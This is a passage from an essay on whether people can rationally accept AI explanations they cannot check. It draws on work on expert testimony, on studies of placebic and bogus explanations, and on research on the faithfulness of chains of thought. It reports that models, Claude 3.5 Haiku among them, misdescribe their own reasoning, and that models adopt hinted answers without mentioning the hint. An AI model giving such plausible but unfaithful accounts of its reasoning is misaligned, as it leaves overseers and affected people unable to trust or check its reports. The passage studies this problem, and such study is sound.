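Few readers could test the impression Marks and colleagues had of assistants during 2025, so anyone who believes it is taking the researchers' word for it. The same is true of most explanations of AI systems. Whether it is reasonable to accept one depends largely on what the reader knows about the person giving it.

### Relying, accepting and grasping

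Suppose the lender rewrites its letter to Ana, still refusing the loan but adding that her late payment took 10 points off her score and that she would have passed without it. Ana could rely on the system's output, which means acting as if it were right. She could accept the explanation on the lender's word. Or she could grasp it, which means following it well enough to work out what else it implies.

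She can rely on the refusal, accept the explanation or grasp it without doing the other two. If she stops reading at the refusal and gives up her plans because she assumes the system is right about what she can afford, she relies on the output but has no opinion about the explanation. If she believes she was refused because of the late payment, but doesn't know what the points mean and thinks the system misjudged her, she accepts the explanation without grasping it and may well apply to another bank. If she follows the arithmetic but suspects that the lender invented this reason to hide a different one, she grasps the explanation without accepting it or relying on the refusal.

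Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define reliance as practical dependence on a system that performs consistently, and trust as psychological confidence, which can come from understanding or just from familiarity. But people also rely on systems that nobody has tested, so it seems better to treat consistent performance as a good reason to rely on a system than as part of the definition of reliance.

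### Hardwig's case for depending on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is often rational to accept what one cannot check. His argument concerns an expert, A, and a layperson, B, who believes a claim p because A does. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A has carried out the inquiry needed to get evidence for p, and so has good reasons to believe it.
2. B has not carried out this inquiry and lacks the competence to do so. B cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it.
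3. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for instance by knowing that A has studied the question thoroughly.
4. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, then B has good reasons to believe p.
5. Therefore B can rationally believe p without having evidence for it.

Hardwig defends the fourth step by arguing that if it were false, a large share of people's beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, because far more evidence bears on those beliefs than any one person could collect. It would also follow, absurdly, that people become less rational as their society learns more.

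Hardwig insists that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, and this matters just as much for AI. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a neural network from a software vendor. A clerk tells Ana that her late payment was the main reason for the refusal. The clerk heard this from the lender's engineer, who read it in the vendor's software. If the vendor tested whether the reasons the software displays match what the network computes, Ana's belief may be well founded, even at third hand. If nobody did, no one in the chain has any evidence. It might still be reasonable for Ana to believe the clerk, since Hardwig accepts that phoney or mistaken experts sometimes mislead careful people.

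Hardwig also concludes that laypeople should usually not make up their own minds on matters that experts have studied. They can raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether the objections are good. He makes an exception if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, refuses to admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more when a layperson raises them than when another expert does, because the other expert can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. Ana can't do that, so she has good reason to care that the lender would like the correspondence to end.

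Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the claim that B has no evidence, and argues that we can drop that claim and still recognise how much experts depend on one another. This seems right. If competent engineers usually identify the correct cause, an engineer's word makes it more likely that the late payment was the cause, which is what evidence ordinarily does. Hardwig expected a dispute over the word "evidence" and thought most of his argument would still hold, as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

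### Choosing between two experts

Suppose the lender's engineer says Ana's late payment decided her case, but a consultant working for a consumer group says it was her postcode. Hardwig thought that when experts disagree and nobody can rank them, a layperson has to suspend belief or choose on nonrational grounds. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful and describes five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and their track records.

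Ana probably can't judge the arguments themselves, because they rest on technical claims she can't check. But she can watch how the argument goes. If the consultant answers every point the engineer makes, and the engineer never answers the consultant's, Goldman would count this as some evidence that the consultant knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce those too. Ana can also check any non-technical claims, such as whether she paid late.

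The agreement of other experts is useful only if they have some independence from one another. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the late payment decided the case, X the first expert's belief in H, and Y the second expert's. The weight of their joint testimony is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor on the right is the weight of the first expert's opinion, and the second is what the other expert adds. Suppose an engineer believes such a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The first factor is then 4, and if Ana started at 50%, she should now be 80% confident. An equally good expert who worked independently and agreed would add another factor of 4 and raise her confidence to about 94%. An expert who always repeats the engineer's opinion adds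 a factor of 1, so her confidence stays at 80% however many such experts she asks. Someone who agrees with the engineer only some of the time also adds a factor of 1 if they are as likely to agree when the engineer is wrong as when the engineer is right.

Experts on AI systems can easily fail to be independent, because they may all use the same software. If ten consultants run LIME on the lender's network and LIME is wrong about it, all ten may name the same wrong reason. Ana would learn more from one consultant who used a method with different weaknesses.

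Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because they show that established experts consider someone competent. The value of a credential therefore depends on how well established the field is. According to Afroogh and colleagues, researchers in explainable AI do not agree on what its basic terms mean, whom explanations are for or how to measure success. A credential in this field may therefore show little more than training in one school's methods.

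Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The engineer works for the lender, and the consultant's employer campaigns against lenders, so Ana should discount what both say to some extent. The same caution applies to research on Claude's internals by Anthropic, which sells the model. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to notice, for instance if researchers trying to win funding habitually exaggerate how much their methods reveal.

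Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Ana could test the engineer in a similar way. If the engineer says that the network will approve her once the late payment is off her record, and it does, that is evidence for the engineer's explanation. But Ana will never be able to see the network's reasons as people in Santa Fe can see the sky. She can check only what the explanation implies about decisions, and a surrogate can predict decisions well while getting the reasons wrong. The most useful predictions are therefore those on which the experts disagree, such as what would happen if Ana changed only her postcode.

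### Knowing the reason without understanding it

If the evidence favours the engineer, and the engineer is right, Ana may come to know that she was refused because of the late payment. Knowing a cause is less than understanding it, as Páez argued, and *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) gives a reason why being told a cause is usually not enough for understanding. Hills writes about morality. Someone whose friend tells them that eating meat is wrong may come to know that it is, but understanding why takes several abilities. They must be able to follow an explanation and put it into their own words, and to reason from the explanation to the conclusion and back, both in this case and in similar ones. Hills thinks people develop such abilities mostly through practice, much as they learn to swim or ride a bicycle.

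Ana can repeat what the engineer told her, but she can't say what the network would do with a six-year customer who had paid late once. Hills does not apply her account to AI, and she thinks it is generally fine to take someone's word on non-moral matters. Her worry that deferring to others falls short of virtue has little to do with credit scores. But her point about abilities doesn't depend on the subject being moral, so it seems to apply to AI too.

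*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* replies that testimony can give the listener understanding if she cooperates with the speaker instead of simply deferring. Ana could ask the engineer about the six-year customer, guess the answer to another case, and have the engineer correct her. After enough of this, she would have the abilities that Hills describes. There is some evidence that this kind of exchange helps people understand AI in particular. Afroogh and colleagues report a review of 34 explanation systems, which found that interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding and was the most underused approach.

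Hills could answer that Ana's understanding came from her practice, which the engineer's words only guided. The distinction may make little practical difference, since either way a conversation can lead to understanding that a one-line letter can't. But a letter can sometimes be enough. If the lender still used its original rule and printed it in full, Ana could apply it to new cases at once, because she already knows how to subtract.

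Even if testimony gives people only knowledge and not understanding, that is no reason to refuse it. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but doubts that ignoring reliable testimony would help them understand moral questions any better. Ana would not understand the network any better if she ignored the engineer. Jones and Schroeter (2014) maintain that someone who learns a moral reason from testimony can also act for that reason. Ana can likewise pay on time, even if she never learns how the network uses the information.

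### The comparison with physics and vaccines

One argument against demanding explanations of AI is that people already accept science they haven't checked. Most people believe what physicists say about subatomic particles, and vaccinate their children, without reading any of the research. When we say that people understand particle physics, we mean that a few specialists do. If that is acceptable for physics, it is hard to see why a credit-scoring network should meet a higher standard.

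It is normal to accept things on authority, as ordinary people do with physics. But physicists understand their theories, so people who trust them are relying on someone who has the evidence. It is possible that nobody fully understands a large neural network, in which case there might be no one who has the evidence for an explanation of it.

Physics is not quite as different as this suggests. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Hardwig concludes that either people can know such results without having the evidence themselves, or only the community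 knows them.

Physics depends on someone having the evidence for each part and on the parts fitting together, not on any one person understanding everything. Explanations of large neural networks don't yet meet even this weaker standard. The diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, still contain parts that nobody can interpret.

In medicine, people can know that a treatment works without knowing how. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, quotes the ethicist Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. The evidence that a drug works can come from trials, which compare patients who take it with patients who don't.

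Whether it matters that nobody understands the network therefore depends on which claim Ana is accepting. If the engineer tells her that the network correctly predicts for 95% of borrowers whether they will repay, the evidence could come from tests on past loans, and she can accept the claim much as she accepts a vaccine. If the engineer tells her that the network refused her because of a late payment, someone needs evidence about how it treated her application, which an accuracy test doesn't provide.

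### Can reliability replace explanation?

If tests can show that a system works, people may not need it explained. London argues this about medicine. He thinks preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one will harm patients where doctors know little about the underlying causes, for instance by leaving some diseases undiagnosed. He adds that relying on theory has sometimes led doctors to choose harmful treatments.

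Buijsman replies that London is comparing AI with the wrong thing. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it helped patients with similar symptoms. An AI system that recommends treatments does part of the doctor's job, so it is fair to ask for its reasons too. But he accepts that this does not settle the question, because patients may trust doctors for their past success rather than their reasons.

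Durán and Jongsma defend a more general position, computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an AI system's results if the system is a reliable process, even if nobody can explain the results. Their standard of reliability includes more than accuracy in tests. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well but would still fail this standard, because experts do not consider face shape a reliable sign of criminality.

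Durán and Jongsma also think that explanations lead to a regress. If a surrogate explains a black box, people need a reason to believe the surrogate, then a reason to believe whatever supports it, and so on. Buijsman (2023) replies that the regress can stop, because some explanations correctly describe part of a system's behaviour. For example, anyone who can run the lender's network can check the claim that Ana would have passed with an income of 50 thousand.

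Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing post-hoc explanation with verification. Domain experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making any claim about how the system works internally. At a lender, for example, credit specialists might compare the system's predictions with what borrowers later repaid.

Buijsman's 2026 paper gives two replies to the idea that reliability is enough. One is that a reliable system does not guarantee good decisions, because people often make the final choice. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and could change their answers after seeing those of an AI system that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without AI help, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional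 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. These results don't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman admits that the usual methods of explanation have made little difference. In a few studies, though, explanations designed to make the system's answers easier to check reduced overreliance.

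His other reply is about procedure, and would apply even if the outcomes were just as good. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which means being able to present their interests, plan within the rules and hold others to account for mistakes. Seth Lazar holds that explanations help legitimate the power AI systems exert over people. Ana may be among the 5% of cases the lender's network gets wrong, but being told that it is right 95% of the time gives her no way to argue that she is. Publishing the network's goals, error rates and biases would help her object to the system as a whole, but not to her own refusal.

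The procedural argument does not require the lender to explain its network. Buijsman thinks the important thing is that someone can explain the decision, which is possible if the network does not make it. He gives the example of a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee reviews every other claim without AI help, so a person can always explain a rejection. The lender could likewise let its network approve loans but never refuse them.

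This works well for insurance claims, but loans are harder. Buijsman says nobody needs to contest an approved claim, but a borrower who can't keep up the repayments may have good reason to ask why the lender approved her. The employee would also know that the network had not approved Ana, and might lean towards refusal for that reason alone. It would be worth checking whether employees decide differently when they see the same applications without knowing this.

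### Conditions for accepting an explanation

Hardwig and Goldman's work suggests three conditions for accepting an explanation that one cannot check:

- The source is competent, which means having evidence about the process that the explanation describes or relying on someone who does.
- Someone sufficiently independent of the source has checked the explanation in a way that could have exposed a mistake.
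- The source stands to lose something if the explanation is wrong.

Ana needs some reason to think that these conditions hold, though she does not have to be certain. The original letter, "your credit history was insufficient", gave her very little reason. The clerk who chose the wording may never have seen how the system reached its decision, and nothing suggested that anyone had checked it. The lender also risked nothing, because the statement was too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

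Ana's position would be better if an engineer had run an erasure test and found that the network approved her application when the late payment was removed. An outside auditor could repeat this test on a sample of refusals chosen without the lender's help. A law or contract could require the lender to reconsider Ana's application and compensate her if the stated reason turned out to be false. She would still depend on other people, including the auditor, but a mistake would be more likely to be discovered.

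The penalty has to be for mistakes, since the wrong incentive can make a source less reliable. Goldman mentions expert witnesses who regularly appear for the defence and have a financial interest in testifying strongly, because their reputation depends on it. An auditor who expects to lose the lender's business after an unfavourable report similarly has a financial interest in a favourable one. Ana would have more reason to believe the auditor if someone other than the lender chose and paid them.

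How strictly to apply the conditions depends on the stakes and on whether there are reasons for doubt. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. That seems sensible for an explanation of why a streaming service recommended a film. When a lender explains why it refused a loan, its interest in the outcome is already a reason to want evidence beyond its own statement.

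A source can carry out a process and still be unable to explain it reliably. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, so a user who accepted its explanation without an outside check would have been misled.

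## Explanations that convince without informing

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 would convince most people who learned to add at school. Asking them whether the claim looked right would show that it was plausible, but not whether it was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to use in court. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. A nonsensical explanation might make her suspicious, but a sensible one that misrepresents the model could influence the sentence she gives without anyone noticing.

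### Checking an explanation against the model

A test of faithfulness can depend on human opinion even if nobody rates the explanations. Some researchers collect the reasons people would give for the correct answer, then score an explanation by how well it matches them. Suppose a model has learned to rate a film review as positive whenever it names a certain director. A faithful explanation would highlight the director's name, but it would score badly because people would highlight words like "wonderful". Jacovi and Goldberg reject this scoring because explanations also have to work for a model's mistakes, and people's own reasons are a poor guide to those.

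They also make no exception for models that are supposed to be understandable by design. Some researchers treated a network's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each word, as a built-in explanation. Later work cast doubt on whether these weights faithfully reflect how the network reaches its output.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful means comparing it with the model, which usually requires an assumption about how models reason. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests assume two models reason in the same way if they make the same predictions, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. But a pocket calculator and Claude 3.5 Haiku both answer 95 to 36 + 59, and they compute it differently. Other tests assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs with similar outputs, and the lender's rule is a counterexample. Suppose two people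 each have an income of 60 thousand and one late payment, but one has been a customer for slightly less than five years and the other for slightly more. The system approves both but deducts 10 points for the late payment only from the newer customer's score, so the correct explanations differ.

A crude test can expose explanation methods that ignore the model. Adebayo and colleagues, cited in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), looked for methods that give the same output after a model's weights are replaced with random ones. Such an explanation might look sensible, but it contains nothing about what the model has learned. The 2026 paper argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation, which means using the explanation to predict what the model will do when someone intervenes in it and seeing whether the prediction comes true. Readers' opinions can't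 provide such a check, because readers would say the same about an unchanged explanation of a scrambled model.

### "Because I have to make copies"

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. At a New York university, experimenters with 5 or 20 pages to copy asked 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine to let them go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since everyone at a copying machine has copies to make. The rest heard the request with "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person waiting, and big if the experimenter had more.

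| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, and that they consider the reason's content only when agreeing takes some effort.

The researchers also tried letters, which are closer to Ana's case. They sent a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. It asked, for example, whether forests or playgrounds were more enjoyable. Doctors returned it 55% of the time when the covering letter took a form the researchers considered normal, such as a signed request, and 32% of the time when it didn't. The people from the directory did the opposite, returning it 20% of the time with the normal forms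 and 37% with the unusual ones. The researchers suggested that these people were used to different kinds of letters. That may be true, but they proposed it only after seeing the result, so it is weak support for the theory.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), argues that the copying-machine data are too noisy to support much. The difference between 93% and 60% is 14 people out of 15 against 9 out of 15. That is a gap of 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to enormous. If we combine small and big favours, the rates are 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. The gap between no reason and an empty reason is then 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. Gelman mainly objects to the popular version of the theory, in which any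 reason works as well as a good one, and doesn't say that the theory itself is false. The combined figures don't support the popular version even at face value.

Later experiments cast doubt on the finding. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), by the psychologist Valerie Folkes, reports three more experiments at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. Fewer people let someone go ahead of them when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening. Two of the experiments included requests from the original study, and neither reproduced its result, though they were not exact repeats. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

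If Langer is right, an empty reason should not convince Ana. Losing a loan matters much more to her than waiting while someone copies five pages, so she would probably read the letter closely.

### A diet app with no algorithm

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations on software users. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use a phone app to plan a day's meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones ("placebic", as in placebo) and ten saw fuller ones. In the empty version, the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The fuller version added that the algorithm used them to calculate figures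 such as her body mass index and minimum calorie intake.

| Number of people out of 10 who… | No explanation | Empty | Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

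Eight people out of ten said the empty explanations made the algorithm more understandable, although they could have worked out everything in the explanations from the task description. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe the answers without making statistical claims.

Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. First, the empty explanation of the meals told people that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended one, because the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is uninformative, but the promise may have persuaded people, since all four in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Second, only the fuller explanations mentioned how certain the system was, and the four people who chose the salad after reading them said this certainty impressed them.

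The researchers also simulated the app's recommendations without an algorithm, so the fuller explanations described calculations that never took place. The experiment therefore compares vague explanations with detailed ones, and doesn't show whether people respond differently to true and false ones. Eiband and colleagues sensibly conclude that studies of explanations should include a placebo group, as drug trials do. If an explanation works better than no explanation but no better than a placebo, its content may have contributed nothing.

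Unconvincing explanations can also lead people to underrate a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants used an image classifier that explained its individual answers. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had seen it classify images. A developer who wants good ratings therefore has a reason to make explanations look sensible, whether or not the model works sensibly.

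### Random lyrics and the Eurovision Song Contest

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested detailed but baseless explanations, which they call "bogus explanations". Each of 80 participants saw the lyrics of ten old Eurovision entries, heard a short clip of each song and guessed whether it had come first or last. They then saw what they believed were an AI's predictions and could change their guesses. The researchers had arranged for the predictions to be right half the time. Half the participants also read a reason for each prediction. The researchers produced each reason by picking a section of the lyrics at random and asking ChatGPT to explain the prediction as though that section had influenced it most.

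When the AI contradicted them, participants in both groups switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 who read the bogus explanations. Yet those who read the explanations reported more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 on a questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for those without explanations.

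This pattern may be an accident. Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in willingness to switch, and a gap of three people could easily arise by chance. Only 31 of the 80 participants answered the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations was also more accurate before seeing any predictions (70% against 63%) and had spent longer on its guesses, so its members may have had better reason to stick to them.

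Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo. Nobody remarked on this, though the researchers had said that the AI worked only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Five said they sounded plausible but that the AI didn't have enough information to predict well.

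Those five people found the explanations believable but doubted the system that had supposedly produced them, which is a problem for treating believability as a single quantity. Someone who found an explanation plausible could also report trusting the system and still keep their own answer. A plausibility rating, a trust questionnaire and a count of changed minds may therefore produce different results for the same explanation. It seems clearest to use "believability" only for acceptance of the explanation itself, and to treat trust in the system and willingness to follow it as possible effects. In the diet app these rose together. In the song contest they may not have, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer, as Spillner and colleagues suggest.

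### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Nobody in these experiments had much at stake. The researchers had no reason to hide how a real system worked, but lenders may have reason to hide how theirs do.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, base an argument on this. They call a context "adversarial" if the people who provide and receive an explanation have opposed interests, and "cooperative" if they want the same thing. Their argument goes roughly like this:

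1. People want explanations so that they can decide whether to trust a system, contest its decisions or do better next time. An explanation helps with these only if it is correct.
2. A lender knows that an applicant may use its explanation against it. It therefore has an incentive to give one that she can't contest, whether or not it reveals how the system works.
3. A complicated black box has no unique true reason for its decision. Reasonable post-hoc methods give different reasons for the same output.
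4. The provider chooses the method, its settings, the model and often the data that the method uses for comparison. All of these affect the explanation.
5. An outsider can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model, but has no objective standard for preferring one consistent explanation to another.
6. The recipient therefore can't rely on the explanation, even if nobody can show that it is false.

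The experiments in the paper mainly support the third and fourth steps. One experiment applied four explanation methods to the same prediction of a person's income, which was based on 12 inputs. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first input, while a method based on counterfactual explanations ranked the ninth highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In another test, two types of model made the same diabetes prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP sometimes explained the same prediction differently for each model.

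The two explanations in the diabetes result might both be right, because the models calculate their outputs in different ways. One was a linear regression and the other a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A result on breast cancer is more worrying, because SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same classifier after training on random labels.

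The calculations a network carried out are a matter of fact, and research like that on Claude 3.5 Haiku can recover some of them. But there is no unique way to divide responsibility for an output among the inputs, and in that sense a black box has no unique true reason for its output. The same holds for the lender's simple rule. Ana would have got the loan with an income of 50 thousand, with no late payment, or after more than five years as a customer. All three statements are true, and she could verify each of them if she could run the system. But if the letter mentions only her income, she has no reason to check whether the bank recorded the late payment correctly. Buijsman's point that some explanations are simply correct does not help her, because the problem is what the letter leaves out.

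Auditors can't easily make the explanations trustworthy either. To check them, an auditor must at least be able to submit test cases to the system. Bordt and colleagues argue that with this access she should ignore the lender's explanations and test directly for discrimination, using cases she picks herself. Access to the code and training data would let her confirm that the lender had applied an explanation method properly, but not that it had chosen the right one. Ignoring the explanations is good advice for auditors, but other people may still need them. A finding that the lender refuses too many people from one district wouldn't tell Ana why it refused her.

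Bordt and colleagues also explain why people can often trust a human expert's reasons. A client who deals with an expert for years will eventually notice bad explanations and stop trusting the expert. But the lender may write to Ana only once, which would give her little chance to notice a bad explanation.

The argument doesn't apply to cooperative contexts. A developer looking for a fault in her own model gains nothing from a flattering explanation. Neither do scientists using a model to find patterns in their data, or a company developing a skin cancer detection system with the doctors who will use it. For them, each of a hundred different counterfactual explanations may be a useful idea. But the context can change even if the system doesn't. If a patient later sued over a missed cancer, the company and the patient would have opposed interests, and the patient's lawyers should read the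 company's explanations with that in mind.

An explanation can fail to inform even when shared interests remove the motive to mislead. Jessica Hullman, writing on Gelman's blog, reports a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors, about an extension of SHAP that gives credit to combinations of inputs as well as single ones. It can represent a model faithfully if it includes combinations as large as any that matter to the model. For the lender's score, pairs are enough, because the only inputs that interact are late payments and years as a customer. But with 30 inputs, there are more than a billion possible combinations. Ordinary SHAP reduces these to an average for each input, which may mean very little. The method's guarantees are therefore strongest for models so simple that people hardly need an explanation.

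### What a chain of thought leaves out

Many language models write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that comes before an answer, and people naturally read it as an explanation of how the model reached that answer. To test whether that explanation is accurate, researchers often add a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model adopts that answer and whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. As *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Anthropic researchers in 2025 both found that models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The Anthropic study tested reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in text before answering, so longer reasoning had not removed the problem.

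*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, shows how much care the measurement takes. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and its hints always suggest a wrong answer. If the model changes to that answer, the hint is very probably the cause. The questions are open-ended, because a model choosing at random among a few options would often pick the hinted one anyway. Another language model then judges whether each chain of thought explicitly acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is

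faithfulness = (changes to the hinted answer that the chain of thought attributes to the hint) / (all changes to the hinted answer)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, then changes 200 answers to match a hint, and its chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 60 of those cases. The score is 60/200 = 30%. The 800 unchanged answers don't count, so the score doesn't measure how easily hints sway the model. A model that changed only ten answers and never acknowledged the hint would score zero, although it would have misled far fewer people.

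Studies also differ in what they count as acknowledging a hint. The judge in *CRoS* requires an explicit statement that the hint influenced the answer. The judge in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) accepts text that calls an option "the expected answer", or even text that mentions the suggestion in order to reject it. Two studies could therefore report quite different rates for the same model and text, and a rise from one year to the next may only reflect a more lenient judge.

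Experiments with hints also test only whether a chain of thought leaves out an influence that the researchers planted. The chain of thought could mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else that affected the answer.

Chains of thought are more informative when a model needs them to get its answer. Emmons and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicated the result across eleven models. In the simple version of the experiment, the prompt contains the suggested answer. In the complex version, the model has to calculate that answer from a hint, and a judge checks whether the intermediate steps appear in the text. A model can adopt a ready-made answer without mentioning it, but it tends to write down the steps when it needs several to work the answer out. The replication used only questions that each model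 could answer without a hint, because a model that doesn't know the answer may follow a hint simply because it has nothing else to go on.

This is encouraging for people who want to monitor how models tackle hard problems. But which problems are hard depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and a more capable model may do the same with calculations that today's models have to write out.

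Some researchers think a chain of thought should not be read as an explanation. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Levy and colleagues regard it as part of the model's computation that happens to be in words, more like scratch paper than a message to a reader. Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models often keep producing reasoning text long after they have settled on an answer. Such text could be clear, relevant and correct but have no effect on the output, and a reader could not tell this from the text alone.

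### Self-explanations as a guide to behaviour

A self-explanation that leaves something out may still contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much. In one of its examples, a model answers a question about a patient from a heart disease dataset and explains its answer. A second model then tries to predict what the first will say about a related case. If the second model predicts better with the explanation than without it, the explanation must contain some information about how the first model behaves. The related cases come from real data, whereas earlier studies often invented them. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. The paper also finds that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, which suggests that their explanations contain information an outside observer would not have.

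Whether better predictions are evidence of faithfulness depends on what "faithfulness" means. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tests both human users and language models acting as judges, treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. But the addition method taught in school predicts Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct sums even though the model uses a different method, so better predictions alone don't show that an explanation is faithful.

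The positive results are compatible with those from the hint experiments. A model's explanations could cite the factors that decide most of its answers but omit an influence that matters only occasionally. They would then improve predictions on average but still be wrong whenever that influence was decisive, much as the telephone staff's rule of thumb was wrong only about long-standing customers. Suppose a language model handled loan applications and Ana suspected that her postcode had counted against her. A good average would not settle the question. Someone would have to resubmit her application with only the postcode changed and, if the decision changed too, check whether the model's original explanation had mentioned the postcode.

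## Whether success at one aim brings success at the others

If a language model's explanations left out Ana's postcode but still helped people predict most of its loan decisions, they would succeed at prediction but fail at understanding, at least in her case. Philosophers of science were debating whether either aim can be achieved without the other long before people sought explanations of AI.

### The barometer and the flagpole

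In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event and predicting it both consist of deriving it from general laws and the conditions at the time. The derivation is a prediction if it comes before the event and an explanation if it comes afterwards. If this "symmetry thesis" were right, anyone who could properly predict a system's output could also explain it, and anyone who could explain it could have predicted it.

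A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm, because low air pressure causes both. Someone who knows only that storms tend to follow falling barometers can decide when to carry an umbrella, but might also wrongly think that holding the needle still could prevent a storm. A surrogate model can likewise predict a system's outputs without explaining them. The model ProPublica fitted to COMPAS may have predicted COMPAS's scores partly from race even if COMPAS never used race.

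A defender of the thesis could reply that the link between barometers and storms is not a law, since it fails when someone tampers with the needle. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example is harder to answer. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, using the same law and with the same certainty, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow.

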